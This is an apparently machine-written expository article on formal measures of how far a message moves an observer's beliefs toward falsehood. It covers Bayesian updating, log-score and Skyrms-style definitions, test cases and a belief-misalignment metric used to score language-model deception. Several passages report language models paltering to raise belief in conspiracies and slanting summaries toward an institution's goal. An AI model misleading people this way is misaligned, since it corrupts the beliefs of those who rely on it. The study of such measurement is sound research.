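# Measures of how far an observer's belief has moved toward falsehood

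## The observer, the truth and four test cases

A measure of misleadingness quantifies how much an agent's words or actions have made an observer's beliefs less accurate, by comparing the beliefs before and after with the truth. Philosophers use such measures to decide which animal signals count as deceptive, economists use them to study reports and sales talk, and AI researchers use them to score language models and to train them to mislead less. There are several competing measures, and for some messages they give opposite results about whether the observer ended up better or worse informed.

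A house seller can mislead a buyer without saying anything false. In an example from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a buyer needs several bedrooms, and the seller truthfully tells her that the house has many bathrooms. She assumes that it has many bedrooms too, and goes to view a house that doesn't. The paper also describes a seller who answers the question "Is it quiet?" by praising a bakery five minutes away. Neither reply is false, but the bathroom remark made the buyer's beliefs about the house less accurate. Measuring how much less accurate requires knowing what she believed at the start, what she believed afterwards, and how she got from one to the other.

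### How a message moves a belief

The usual model begins with a list of states, the possibilities that the observer considers. Exactly one of them is the true state. The observer's prior is the set of probabilities she gives the states before the agent does anything, and her posterior is the set she holds afterwards. The agent has a policy, a rule for choosing a message or action in each state, which may leave something to chance. Bayes' rule connects these pieces. If $P(s)$ is the prior probability of state $s$, and $\pi(m \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent sends message $m$ in that state, the posterior is

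$$P(s \mid m) = \frac{P(s)\,\pi(m \mid s)}{\sum_{s'} P(s')\,\pi(m \mid s')}$$

The observer multiplies each state's prior probability by the chance of getting this message in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose the buyer thinks the neighbourhood is equally likely to be quiet or noisy. It is noisy, but the seller says it is quiet, and the buyer expects a seller to be right nine times in ten. "Quiet" then gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and "noisy" gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.9 and 0.1, so the seller's statement has lowered the buyer's probability for the truth from 0.5 to 0.1.

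The bathroom remark works by the same arithmetic, with no false sentence anywhere. All it takes is that the buyer expects to hear about many bathrooms more often when a house has many bedrooms. (Abdulhai and colleagues kept such links between facts out of their experiments, because they doubted that human annotators could judge the resulting deception reliably.)

### Observers who believe what they hear, and observers who discount it

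The policy that enters the formula is the observer's model of the agent, and that model may be wrong. A face-value observer assumes that the agent is honest. In Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, the credulous receiver is the pure form: on hearing that the state lies in some set, he drops every state outside the set and rescales the rest. The listener that Abdulhai and colleagues define is slightly more careful and allows each stated fact a small probability of being false, as the buyer above did. (In their experiments they obtained the listener's actual beliefs by querying a language model.)

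A policy-aware observer uses the agent's real policy in the formula. Suppose this seller says "quiet" about every quiet neighbourhood and also about six noisy ones in ten. A buyer who knows this gives "quiet" a weight of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and "noisy" a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and ends at 0.625 for quiet and 0.375 for noisy. If the seller says "quiet" about every house, the word carries no information and the aware buyer stays at 0.5. The same false sentence about the same noisy street can therefore leave the buyer's belief in the truth at 0.1, 0.375 or 0.5, depending on who is listening and what they know, so the choice of observer model determines a good part of the score.

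This kind of discounting is familiar. In Crawford's (2019) lecture slides, *Deceived while Rational*, a fifteenth-century archbishop urges Henry VI to endow a college with "really, really, really" liberal maintenance, and the king counts the "really"s and allows for the exaggeration. Listeners can discount sellers' inflated claims and glowing letters of recommendation in the same way. Sobel calls such fully anticipated lies puffery, and by his definition they deceive nobody. Even an agent who is known to lie can be informative. *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (2026) treats speakers who lie whenever the truth would not favour them, but only within rules that the listener knows. The listener can then infer that the true state is one in which the speaker could have made this statement.

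Discounting can also lead an observer to a false belief. Crawford retells an episode from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms* in which the general Kongming lies in ambush on one of two escape routes and lights campfires there, accurately signaling his position. His enemy Cao Cao expects a trick, concludes that the road with the fires must be the safe one, and is caught on it. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, make the same point about financial and other reports, which can be literally true and still mislead a reader who expects exaggeration and discounts them.

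Even an observer who knows the policy exactly can be moved toward a falsehood. The buyer who arrives at 0.625 is perfectly calibrated, because five in eight of the neighbourhoods this seller calls quiet really are quiet. For the other three, she still ends up further from the truth than she began. A good policy model protects the observer on average, over many messages, but a measure of misleadingness usually has to score a single message in a single state.

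It is harder to say how much real observers know about an agent's policy. Crawford notes that when the two sides' interests are directly opposed and messages are free, an observer in equilibrium (where each side correctly anticipates the other's strategy) should ignore what the agent says. Yet before D-Day the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary, and the Germans overdefended Calais. A proposal by the philosopher Gregory McWhirter, discussed in Fallis and Lewis's *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, covers an intermediate case, in which the observer knows the policy of the average sender but not that of the individual sender. A rogue can then exploit the trust that others have earned. For example, if most people say "I love you" only when they mean it, someone who doesn't mean it can still be believed.

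### Lying, misleading and deceiving

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the philosopher James Edwin Mahon gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that this person believe it. Sobel drops the intention and requires only that the message's accepted meaning differ from what the speaker takes to be the state. Both definitions concern what the speaker says, so one can identify a lie without knowing what the listener ended up believing.

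An agent misleads when it moves the observer's belief further from the truth, whatever the cause or motive. It deceives when it misleads non-accidentally, because it intends to or gains by it. In one of Mahon's examples, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. She misled him but did not lie, and many philosophers would deny that she deceived him.

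Lying and misleading can each occur without the other. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing this to be false. The comrade happens to be there, so the lie gives the interrogators a true belief. Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of a seller who calls a small house big. The buyer infers that it has many bedrooms, which it does. If bedrooms are what she cares about, the lie has made her beliefs about the house more accurate. Deliberately misleading someone with true statements is called paltering. For example, when asked whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, Mary answers that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but it misleadingly suggests that she hasn't seen him, when she had a date with him the night before.

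Language models palter too. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers told a model to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate information. The restriction weakened its arguments considerably, but people's belief in the conspiracies still rose by a statistically significant amount. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested how models slant a fixed set of facts. It gave 12 model configurations 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against, and compared each model's neutral summary with one it wrote for an institution with a goal, such as raising enrolment. The models hardly ever changed which facts they included, but they moved favourable facts forward and, above all, described the facts in more favourable language. On a framing scale from −1 to 1, every configuration shifted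 toward the goal, by between 0.15 and 0.30. The study scored only the summaries and did not measure what readers came to believe, so its results do not show how far the slant would have misled them.

Bertomeu and Cheynel model a sender who faces separate penalties for lying and for deception. The penalty for lying grows with the squared distance between the report and what the literal language prescribes, and the penalty for deception grows with the squared distance between the receiver's resulting estimate and the sender's own. The literal language is imperfect, as grades are an imperfect record of ability. A heavier penalty on lying makes the sender exaggerate less, but it also holds the report closer to the imperfect language, so the receiver learns less from it. A heavier penalty on deception makes the sender filter out more of the language's noise and exaggerate more, but the receiver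 can predict the exaggeration and subtract it. A regulator who enforces only literal truth can therefore get reports that are more honest but less informative.

### From false beliefs to shifted probabilities

Unlike the traditional definition of deception, the modern measures don't require the observer to believe anything outright. On the traditional definition, as Mahon states it, a deceiver sets out to give someone a false belief, knows or thinks it is false, and succeeds. Fallis and Lewis give two reasons why this definition is too narrow. First, many signals change a probability without producing a belief. A weather report may make someone think rain is more likely without convincing them that it will rain, and a big bluff in poker may create enough doubt to make an opponent fold without convincing them that the bluffer has a strong hand. Second, many animals mislead without being capable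 of intentions about anyone's beliefs, as when an insect has evolved an appearance that fools its predators.

Fallis and Lewis therefore follow the philosopher Brian Skyrms in requiring only that the observer's probabilities end up further from the truth, and that this doesn't happen by accident. This handles the poker bet, but a shift in probability has a size, unlike a false belief, which is either present or absent, so the approach needs a way to measure that size. With two states, the direction of the shift is obvious, because any probability the truth loses goes to the one falsehood. With three or more, the truth can lose probability while one falsehood gains it and another is ruled out, and it is no longer obvious whether the observer is worse off.

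There are four main families of measure:

- The fall in the probability of the true state is the difference between what the observer gave the truth before and what she gives it after, either directly or on a logarithmic scale.
- The probability placed on false propositions is the credence that the observer gives to claims that are not so, taken one at a time or summed over a list.
- The shift in log-odds is the change in the logarithm of the ratio between the truth's probability and that of a particular rival.
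- The divergence from the truthful-policy posterior is the distance between the observer's actual belief and the belief she would have held had the agent followed an honest reference policy.

Each measure needs a baseline, which can be the observer's prior, the posterior under a truthful policy, or the best belief the agent could have induced. An earlier proposal, *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024), also counts the observer's actions and utility.

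### The four test cases

Four small belief changes show most of the disagreements between these measures. Each has three states, S1, S2 and S3, and S2 is always the true state. The probabilities appear in that order, so the middle number is the probability of the true state.

| Case | Before | After | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | One falsehood drops out; the truth and the other falsehood share its probability equally |
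| Misdirection | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (7/9, 2/9, 0) | One falsehood drops out, but the other takes its probability and some of the truth's |
| Extra help | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (2/9, 7/9, 0) | One falsehood drops out, the other shrinks, and the truth gains from both |
| Confusion | (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | The observer leaned toward the truth and now leans nowhere |

A shell game illustrates elimination. A street performer hides a ball under one of three cups. The observer turns over the third cup and finds it empty, so she rules it out but still doesn't know which of the other two hides the ball. Fallis and Lewis produce the same shift with a signal in an imagined species whose females are terrestrial (S1), amphibious (S2) or purely aquatic (S3) and signal their type to males. If terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal and aquatic females use another, a male who receives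 the shared signal rules out "aquatic" and splits his probability evenly between the other two. An amphibious female who sends the shared signal withholds her exact type from him, but the one possibility he rules out is false.

Misdirection requires a policy in which females of the same type sometimes send different signals. In this case, terrestrial females send the "terrestrial" signal seven times in nine and the "amphibious" signal twice in nine, amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females have their own signal. When an amphibious female sends the "terrestrial" signal, the male correctly rules out "aquatic" but then puts most of his probability on "terrestrial". The probability he gives to the true type falls even though he knows the policy and applies Bayes' rule correctly. Quite different policies can produce exactly the same belief, such as one in which terrestrial females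 always send the "terrestrial" signal, amphibious females send it two times in seven and aquatic females never send it.

The extra-help case uses the first of those policies and the same true state, but here the amphibious female sends the "amphibious" signal, which she does more often. The male learns everything he would have learned from elimination, and his belief also moves strongly toward the truth. This is the control case, in which any sensible measure should show that nobody has misled him.

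The Confusion case does not come from Fallis and Lewis. Here the observer starts with a good idea of the truth and loses it. She half saw the ball go under the middle cup and gives that cup two chances in three, but then the performer makes a remark that leads her to doubt what she saw. The table's numbers require the remark to be four times as likely when the ball is under either outer cup as when it is under the middle one. For example, the performer might always make the remark when the ball is under an outer cup, and make it one time in four when the ball is under the middle cup. The observer ends up equally confident in all three cups, the same state of ignorance in which the other three cases start. Philosophers disagree about whether this counts as deception. Mahon reports that Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted making someone lose a true belief as "negative deception", while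 others, including Mahon, hold that it leaves the victim ignorant rather than deceived.

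## The fall in the probability of the true state

The simplest way to score a message is to look only at what happens to the truth. If $s^*$ is the true state and $m$ is the message, the measure is

$$\ln P(s^*) - \ln P(s^* \mid m)$$

This measure is the logarithm of the probability the observer gave the true state before the message, minus the logarithm of the probability she gave it afterwards. It is positive if the message misled her and negative if it brought her closer to the truth. The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit, which equals 0.693 nats, for logarithms to base 2. The trusting buyer of the house in the noisy street went from 0.5 to 0.1, a fall of 1.609 nats. The buyer who knew how often this seller exaggerates went from 0.5 to 0.375, a fall of only 0.288 nats.

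Bayes' rule shows when a loss occurs. Dividing the posterior by the prior gives

$$\frac{P(s^* \mid m)}{P(s^*)} = \frac{\pi(m \mid s^*)}{P(m)}$$

where $P(m)$ is how often the observer expects this message overall, across all the states. So a message misleads, on this measure, exactly when the observer thinks the agent sends it less often in the true state than in general. In the misdirection case, amphibious females send the "terrestrial" signal two times in nine, while females of all types taken together send it three times in nine. The truth keeps two thirds of its probability and loses ln 1.5, or 0.405 nats.

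| Case | Truth before | Truth after | Fall by subtraction | Fall in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | 1/3 | 1/2 | −0.167 | −0.405 |
| Misdirection | 1/3 | 2/9 | 0.111 | 0.405 |
| Extra help | 1/3 | 7/9 | −0.444 | −0.847 |
| Confusion | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.693 |

Elimination and extra help come out negative, so neither counts as misleading. Misdirection and confusion both do, and confusion gets the higher score.

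### Why take logarithms

Plain subtraction gives the four cases the same signs and order as subtracting logarithms, but it rewards overconfidence. Suppose that six streets in ten are quiet, that the seller and the buyer both know this, and that neither can tell whether this street is quiet. If the buyer stays at 0.6 for quiet, she gives the truth probability 0.6 in six cases out of ten and 0.4 in the other four, which averages 0.52. If the seller persuades her to be certain that the street is quiet, she gives the truth probability 1 in six cases and 0 in four, which averages 0.6. Measured by subtraction, the seller has improved her beliefs on average, even though he knows that her certainty is unfounded.

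Taking logarithms removes this incentive, because the probability of the truth has fallen to zero in four cases out of ten, and the logarithmic loss in those cases is infinite. An accuracy score is called proper if people get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they hold. The log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the truth, is proper, and the measure in this section is the fall in that score.

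Sobel's credulous receiver rules out every state that a message excludes, so his loss is infinite whenever a lie excludes the true state. One such lie makes the average loss infinite, even over thousands of honest messages. A usable average requires an observer who has some doubt about what she hears, as Abdulhai and colleagues' listener does.

### Skyrms's information in favour of a state

Philosophers who study signaling already used a version of this measure. According to Martínez's *Deception as Cooperation*, Skyrms defines the information in a signal in favour of a state as the logarithm of the state's probability given the signal, minus the logarithm of its probability beforehand. For the true state, this is the measure above with its sign reversed, so a misleading signal carries negative information in favour of the truth.

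Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville, in *Signals that make a Difference*, illustrate the definition with the lanterns that warned Paul Revere of the British advance, "one if by land, two if by sea". If an attack by land had probability 0.5 beforehand and one lantern makes it certain, the lantern carries log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit in favour of "by land". If the lookout is right only three times in four, one lantern leaves "by sea" at 0.25. When the British are coming by sea, that signal carries log₂(0.25/0.5) = −1 bit in favour of the truth, the same loss as in the confusion case.

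Skyrms also defines a total quantity of information in a signal, and it is easy to confuse the two. The total is the average of the information in favour of each state, weighted by the probabilities the observer ends up with. It equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the posterior from the prior. For any two probability distributions $p$ and $q$, this divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s) \ln \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

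It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so it measures how far a belief has moved but not whether it moved toward the truth. Misdirection and extra help both come to 0.569 nats, although misdirection moves the male's belief toward a falsehood and extra help moves it equally far toward the truth.

Skyrms counts a signal as misleading if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the signal lowers the probability of the state in which the agent sends it, that is, the fall is positive. The second, that it raises the probability of some false state, is a different measure, covered in the next section. Fallis and Lewis point out that the first condition alone would have suited Skyrms's own measure of the distance between beliefs, KL divergence. The divergence of an observer's belief from complete certainty in the truth is $-\ln P(s^*)$, the log score with its sign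 reversed, so a signal takes the observer further from certainty in the truth exactly when it lowers the probability of the true state.

### Does every fall mislead?

With two states, a fall in the probability of the true state moves the observer's belief toward falsehood. Fallis and Lewis are less sure that it does with three or more. In the misdirection case, the true state loses probability, but the male also correctly rules out "purely aquatic", and perhaps that benefit outweighs the harm.

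Fallis and Lewis show that it doesn't by comparing his beliefs before and after with a third belief, (2/3, 1/3, 0), where the middle number is again the probability of the truth. His posterior, (7/9, 2/9, 0), is clearly worse than this third belief, since it gives the truth less and gives neither falsehood less. His prior, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), gives the truth as much as (2/3, 1/3, 0) does, but spreads the remaining 2/3 evenly over the two falsehoods instead of putting it all on one. Formal epistemologists disagree about whether this difference matters for accuracy. If it doesn't, the two beliefs are equally accurate. If it does, the even spread is better, because giving one falsehood a high probability is worse than giving two falsehoods lower ones. Either way, the prior is at least as accurate as (2/3, 1/3, 0), which is more accurate than the posterior. Accuracy is transitive, so the prior is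 more accurate than the posterior, and the signal misled him.

The argument's main attraction is that it doesn't rely on the log score. It needs only two modest assumptions, both of which people who reject the log score can accept. It also doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Fallis and Lewis describe a family of policies under which the amphibious female misleads by sending the "terrestrial" signal. In this family, terrestrial females send that signal more than twice as often as amphibious females do, which is exactly when the male's probability for the truth drops below 1/3.

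The argument does need an observer who starts with her false probability evenly spread. Suppose the second of three states is true, and an observer moves from (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The truth has lost less than two percentage points, while the falsehood she favoured has lost almost 27. The log measure gives a fall of 0.049 nats, so by this measure she has been very slightly misled. The main rival to the log score is the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between each probability and the truth (1 for the true state, 0 for the others), so lower is better. Hers improves from 0.785 to 0.667. It seems odd to say that someone misled her by talking her out of the falsehood she favoured, so a fall in the truth's probability may not always be enough to show that an observer was misled. Fallis and Lewis don't choose between the two scores, and they don't need to for misdirection.

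### Observers who know the policy gain on average

Although the male in the misdirection case knows the females' policy, a single signal can still mislead him. This can't happen to him on average. To see why, suppose that the observer's prior matches how often the states really occur. Write $P(s \mid m)$ for the correct posterior, the one that follows from the agent's real policy, and $Q(s \mid m)$ for the posterior the observer actually reaches, which may rest on a mistaken model of the agent. Then for any state and message

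$$\ln \frac{Q(s \mid m)}{P(s)} = \ln \frac{P(s \mid m)}{P(s)} - \ln \frac{P(s \mid m)}{Q(s \mid m)}$$

The left side is the observer's gain in log score when $s$ is the true state. Averaging both sides over states and messages, as often as they occur together, gives

$$\text{expected gain} = I(S;M) - \mathbb{E}_m\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid m)\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid m)\big)\big]$$

$I(S;M)$ is the mutual information between state and message, which is Skyrms's total quantity of information averaged over all the messages. It depends only on the prior and the agent's policy. The other term is the average KL divergence of the observer's posterior from the correct one, and it is the loss from her misunderstanding the agent. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) uses the same identity to estimate mutual information in machine learning, where the correct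 posterior is usually unavailable. Dropping the KL term leaves a lower bound on the mutual information that does not involve that posterior.

An observer who knows the policy incurs no such loss. Her expected gain is the whole of the mutual information, which is never negative. An observer with the wrong model can lose on average. For example, the house seller from the previous section says "quiet" about every quiet street and about six in ten noisy ones, and the two kinds of street are equally common. The mutual information is 0.164 nats, so a buyer who knows his policy gains that much per house. The trusting buyer, who thinks he is right nine times in ten, loses 0.235 nats through her mistake, for a net loss of 0.071 per house, so she would do better to ignore him. The seller's policy is the same in both cases and carries information about the street, but she trusts him too much.

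A small game shows how an average gain can hide a misleading message. There are two equally likely types of agent. The first always sends B, and the second sends A or B equally often. An observer who knows this and receives A is certain that she has met the second type. If she receives B, the first type is twice as likely as the second, so she gives them 2/3 and 1/3. The possible outcomes are:

| True type | Message | How often | Truth before and after | Gain in nats |
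|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | B | 1/2 | 1/2 to 2/3 | 0.288 |
| Second | A | 1/4 | 1/2 to 1 | 0.693 |
| Second | B | 1/4 | 1/2 to 1/3 | −0.405 |

The average gain is 0.216 nats, which is the mutual information. But one time in four, the observer meets an agent of the second type who sends B, and this message lowers her probability for the truth from 1/2 to 1/3. An auditor who sees only the average would miss this fall.

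Fallis and Lewis analyse a signal that causes the same shift, from 1/2 to 1/3. They agree that it misleads but doubt that it must be deceptive, because the sender may simply have made a mistake. She earns 4, and could have earned 12 by sending another signal that leaves the receiver's belief unchanged. In the misdirection case, by contrast, the sender already earns the most she can, so she has no reason to change her signal. The probability of the true state falls by a third in both games, so both signals score 0.405 nats. The measure can show how far a signal misled someone, but judging whether this was an accident requires knowing the sender's payoffs.

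### The average within a single state

The averages so far have run over all the states, but an agent also cannot mislead an observer who knows its policy on average within any one state, however informative it is in the others. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove that in every state, averaged over the messages that state produces, the expected logarithm of the truth's posterior probability is at least the logarithm of its prior. The two are equal only if each message is as likely in that state as it is overall. I. J. Good published the result in 1965 and credited it to Alan Turing. Francetich and Kreps asked many colleagues in economics and statistics whether they knew a weaker result, that the truth's expected posterior probability is never below its prior. None of them claimed to know it, but none was surprised by it.

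The expected gain within a state cannot be negative, because it is the KL divergence of the messages' overall frequencies from their frequencies in that state, and KL divergences are never negative. In the game above, the second type gains 0.693 half the time and loses 0.405 half the time, for an average gain of 0.144. B is misleading only because an agent of that type sometimes sends A, which reveals its type. If it always sent B, as the first type does, B would carry no information and would not mislead anyone who knew the policy.

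But this guarantee covers the average shift, not how often shifts go the wrong way. Francetich and Kreps imagine Alice, who thinks a die is probably fair but gives probability 0.1 to its being loaded so that it lands on five with probability 1/5 instead of 1/6. If it is loaded, the first throw has an 80% chance of misleading her by showing another number, which lowers her probability for the truth from 0.1 to about 0.096. A five raises it to about 0.118. On average, the log of that probability still rises, by about 0.003 nats. An agent could similarly mislead a well-informed observer slightly in most conversations and offset this with an occasional frank one.

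There is also a limit to how badly a long series of messages can mislead her. Francetich and Kreps show that the chance that her probability for the true state is below some small level $\varepsilon$ is at most the logarithm of the prior divided by the logarithm of $\varepsilon$. For an observer who starts at 0.5, the chance of being below 0.01 at any given time is therefore at most 15%. The actual limit is tighter, at 0.01/0.5, or 2%, because within the true state the expected value of one divided by the posterior never exceeds one divided by the prior. Both limits assume that she knows the policy, so they do not apply to the trusting house buyer.

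### Surprise at the truth as the speaker sees it

The measure compares the observer's belief with the truth, which the speaker may not know. A seller who sincerely believes that a street is quiet, and says so, misleads the buyer if it is noisy, but few people would call him a deceiver. To judge the speaker, one can calculate the expected fall using the speaker's own probabilities. The quantity $-\ln P(s)$ is known as surprisal, because it is large when something happens that the observer thought unlikely. On this definition, a speaker deceives a listener if he expects his statement to make her more surprised to learn the truth, as he understands it. If $A(s)$ is the speaker's probability for state $s$, and $Q(s)$ and $Q(s \mid m)$ are what he thinks the listener believes before and after, the condition is

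$$\sum_s A(s)\,\big[\ln Q(s) - \ln Q(s \mid m)\big] > 0$$

The trusting buyer raises her probability that the street is quiet from 0.5 to 0.9 when she hears "quiet". A seller who is 80% sure that the street is noisy expects to raise her surprise by 1.17 nats, so he deceives her by saying "quiet". A seller who is 80% sure that it is quiet expects to lower her surprise by 0.15 nats, so he doesn't deceive her, even if he turns out to be wrong. A seller who is 70% sure that it is quiet believes what he says, but he knows that it will make her 90% sure, and he expects to raise her surprise by 0.07 nats. The definition counts him as a deceiver for overstating his confidence. With this buyer, a seller who says "quiet" counts as a deceiver if he is less than about 73% sure that the street is quiet.

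The definition also covers Sartre's prisoner, who accidentally tells his interrogators the truth about his comrade. He expects his message to make the truth more surprising to them, so by this definition he deceives them, even though it makes the truth less surprising. Someone who thinks deception has to succeed would say he only tries to deceive them. The definition doesn't mention intention. It requires only that the speaker have models of the world and of the listener that influence what it says.

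Disagreement between the speaker and the listener is a poor substitute for the listener's surprise at the truth. Suppose a homeowner describes a crack in the wall to a surveyor. She has no idea what caused it, and she expects him to become confident of one particular cause, so she expects his beliefs to end up further from her own. She isn't deceiving him, because she thinks he will probably be right. The two tests agree if the speaker treats the listener's belief as independent of the truth, but an expert's conclusion depends on the truth.

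### Where the lost probability goes

The measure depends only on the probability the observer gives the true state before and after the message, not on how she divides the rest among the falsehoods. It therefore ranks confusion above misdirection. The confused observer loses half the probability she gave the truth, and the misdirected observer loses only a third. But the confused observer ends with no favourite among the three cups, while the misdirected observer puts 7/9 on a falsehood and 2/9 on the truth. Most people would probably say that the misdirected observer is the one who has been deceived, and Mahon would say that the confused observer has not been deceived at all.

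An agent can even create a strong false belief without lowering the probability of the true state. Suppose the second of three states is true, and the agent moves an observer from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/3, 1/3, 0). She now thinks a false state is twice as likely as the true one, but the score is zero because the true state's probability is still 1/3.

A signal can also mislead the observer about what to do while earning a negative score, which means that her probability for the true state has risen. The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* proposes the logarithm of the true state's probability as a measure of accuracy in deceptive signaling, and a reader's comment under it offers a counterexample. Someone is looking for an object that may lie to the north, east, south or west, each with probability 1/4. She asks a witness who knows where it is. Two witnesses in three want to help and point toward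 the object, and the rest want to hinder her and point in the opposite direction. She knows all this. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says that it is in the south. She now gives south 2/3 and north 1/3. Her probability for north has risen from 1/4 to 1/3, which counts as 0.288 nats of help under the measure, but she walks south, directly away from the object.

The same essay describes a firefly that preys on another species by imitating its mating flash. Before any flash, an approaching firefly of the prey species assigns a probability of 1/3 to "mate", 1/6 to "predator" and 1/2 to "nothing here". Once its species has adapted to the imitators, a flash rules out "nothing here" and raises "mate" to 2/3 and "predator" to 1/3. If a predator sent the flash, the probability of the true state has doubled. Fallis and Lewis accept that, for real fireflies of this kind, the signal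 at this stage is sneaky but neither misleading nor deceptive. The commenter replies that the probability of "mate" has also doubled, and that this is what draws the victim in.

An example in another comment shows how much the score depends on the list of states, though the commenter didn't intend it to. Suppose that 2% of people are evil liars and that everyone else tells the truth, half of them good and half of them evil. An evil liar, asked whether he is good, says yes. The listener's probability that he is an evil liar rises from 2% to about 4%, so if the list contains all three states, his lie scores −0.67 nats and counts as helpful. If the list contains only "good" and "evil", the true state is "evil". Its probability falls from 51% to about 4%, so the same lie scores 2.57 nats.

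## Probability placed on false propositions

The log score depends only on the probability the observer assigns to the true state. Other measures are based on the observer's belief in falsehoods. One tests whether any single false state has become more probable to the observer, another adds up the probability on all the false states, and a third adds up the observer's errors on a list of facts. These measures can give different results on whether a message misled the observer at all.

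### A rise in any false state

Skyrms's second condition counts a signal as misleading if it raises the probability of any false state. This makes his first condition redundant, because a signal that lowers the probability of the true state must raise the probability of at least one false state. With three or more states, a signal can also raise the probability of a false state while raising that of the true state.

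In a shell game with three cups, when the observer turns over one cup and finds it empty, her probability for the other wrong cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2. By Skyrms's definition, finding the empty cup has misled her. Fallis and Lewis object that she now knows one place where the ball isn't, which is progress wherever the ball is. The wrong cup has gained probability, but only in the same proportion as the right one. If there are ten cups and she turns over the nine empty ones in turn, each of the first eight raises the probability of every remaining wrong cup. Skyrms's definition therefore counts all eight as misleading, even though she knows where the ball is after the ninth.

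The definition can also count both a shift and its exact reversal as misleading. Suppose the first of three states is true and an observer's probabilities go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). This shift counts as misleading because the second state gains probability. Going straight back also counts as misleading, because the third state gains. Skyrms's condition therefore can't be tracking distance from the truth, since a distance that grows on the way out must shrink on the way back. If the observer instead goes on from (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the third state gains, so this step counts as misleading too. Yet the two steps together raise the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 1/2 and lower the probability of both false ones.

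Kant claimed that universal deception is impossible. Skyrms answered with a game in which, at equilibrium, every signal is deceptive by his definition. Fallis and Lewis point out that each signal in that game works like the empty cup. It eliminates a false state, which raises the probability of the remaining states, including some false ones. The receiver ends up better informed every time, so the game contains no deception.

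In the elimination case, the male's belief has improved by Skyrms's condition, which compares it with what he believed before. One might still feel that the amphibious female wrongs him by hiding her exact type, and some writers do count keeping someone from the truth as deception, but that objection compares his belief with what he could have believed.

### The total on false states

The total probability on the false states is $1 - P(s^*)$. It rises exactly when the probability of the truth falls, so it ranks any two beliefs as the log score does. The rise equals the "fall by subtraction" from the previous section, so it has the same problem with unfounded certainty.

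Which of two shifts is larger can depend on the scale. An observer whose probability for the truth drops from 0.5 to 0.4 puts ten more percentage points on falsehoods, while a drop from 0.02 to 0.01 adds only one. On the log scale, the second drop is larger, at 0.693 nats compared with 0.223 for the first.

### Errors over a list of facts

Abdulhai and colleagues describe the world by a list of $k$ facts, each of which is either true or false, and add up the listener's errors about them. Their measure, belief misalignment, matched human ratings of deception better than the four alternatives they tried. Let $\phi_i$ be 1 if fact $i$ is true and 0 if it is false, let $b_t(i)$ be the listener's probability for fact $i$ after the speaker's $t$-th utterance, and let $n$ be the number of utterances. Then

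$$\text{belief misalignment} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} |\phi_i - b_n(i)| \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} |\phi_i - b_0(i)|\right)$$

Each sum has a simple meaning. Imagine drawing a complete description of the world at random, using the listener's own probabilities. The gap for each fact is the chance that the description gets that fact wrong, so the sum is the number of facts that it gets wrong on average. In symbols, if $d(s, s^*)$ is the number of facts on which state $s$ differs from the true state,

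$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} |\phi_i - b(i)| = \sum_s b(s)\, d(s, s^*)$$

Belief misalignment is the change in the listener's expected number of errors, divided by the number of utterances. This holds even if she thinks the facts are connected.

In one of the paper's conversations, a buyer starts out believing that a house is big and quiet and has a garage, a basement and a backyard. The house has no garage or basement, so she begins with two errors. The seller answers truthfully, and the recorded number of errors starts at 2, stays at 2, then falls to 1 and 0, which gives a score of −2/3. Deceptive regret, a measure taken from earlier work, adds up how far beliefs move regardless of direction. The buyer's beliefs move by 2, 3 and 1, an average of 2, which is high for a truthful seller.

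Changes in belief misalignment can be positive or negative, so those in the middle of a conversation cancel, and the score depends only on the first and last beliefs. If a seller lies and corrects himself before the end, he scores as if he had never lied, even if the buyer acted on the lie before the correction.

The measure also starts from whatever the listener already believed, so it does not penalize a speaker for leaving an error uncorrected. An example that Abdulhai and colleagues present as a success for the measure illustrates this. A charity worker promotes a planned kitchen in Kenya and never mentions that the charity lacks a full team and has not yet helped 100 children. The score is 0.25, which they attribute to false beliefs that the donor develops because of these omissions. But according to the recorded beliefs, the donor held both errors before the worker spoke. The score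 would have been zero without the last reading, in which the donor makes two new errors, thinking that the charity has high administrative costs and no longer believing in the kitchen. The worker had said nothing about high costs and had talked about the kitchen repeatedly, so these errors most likely came from the language model that estimated the donor's beliefs.

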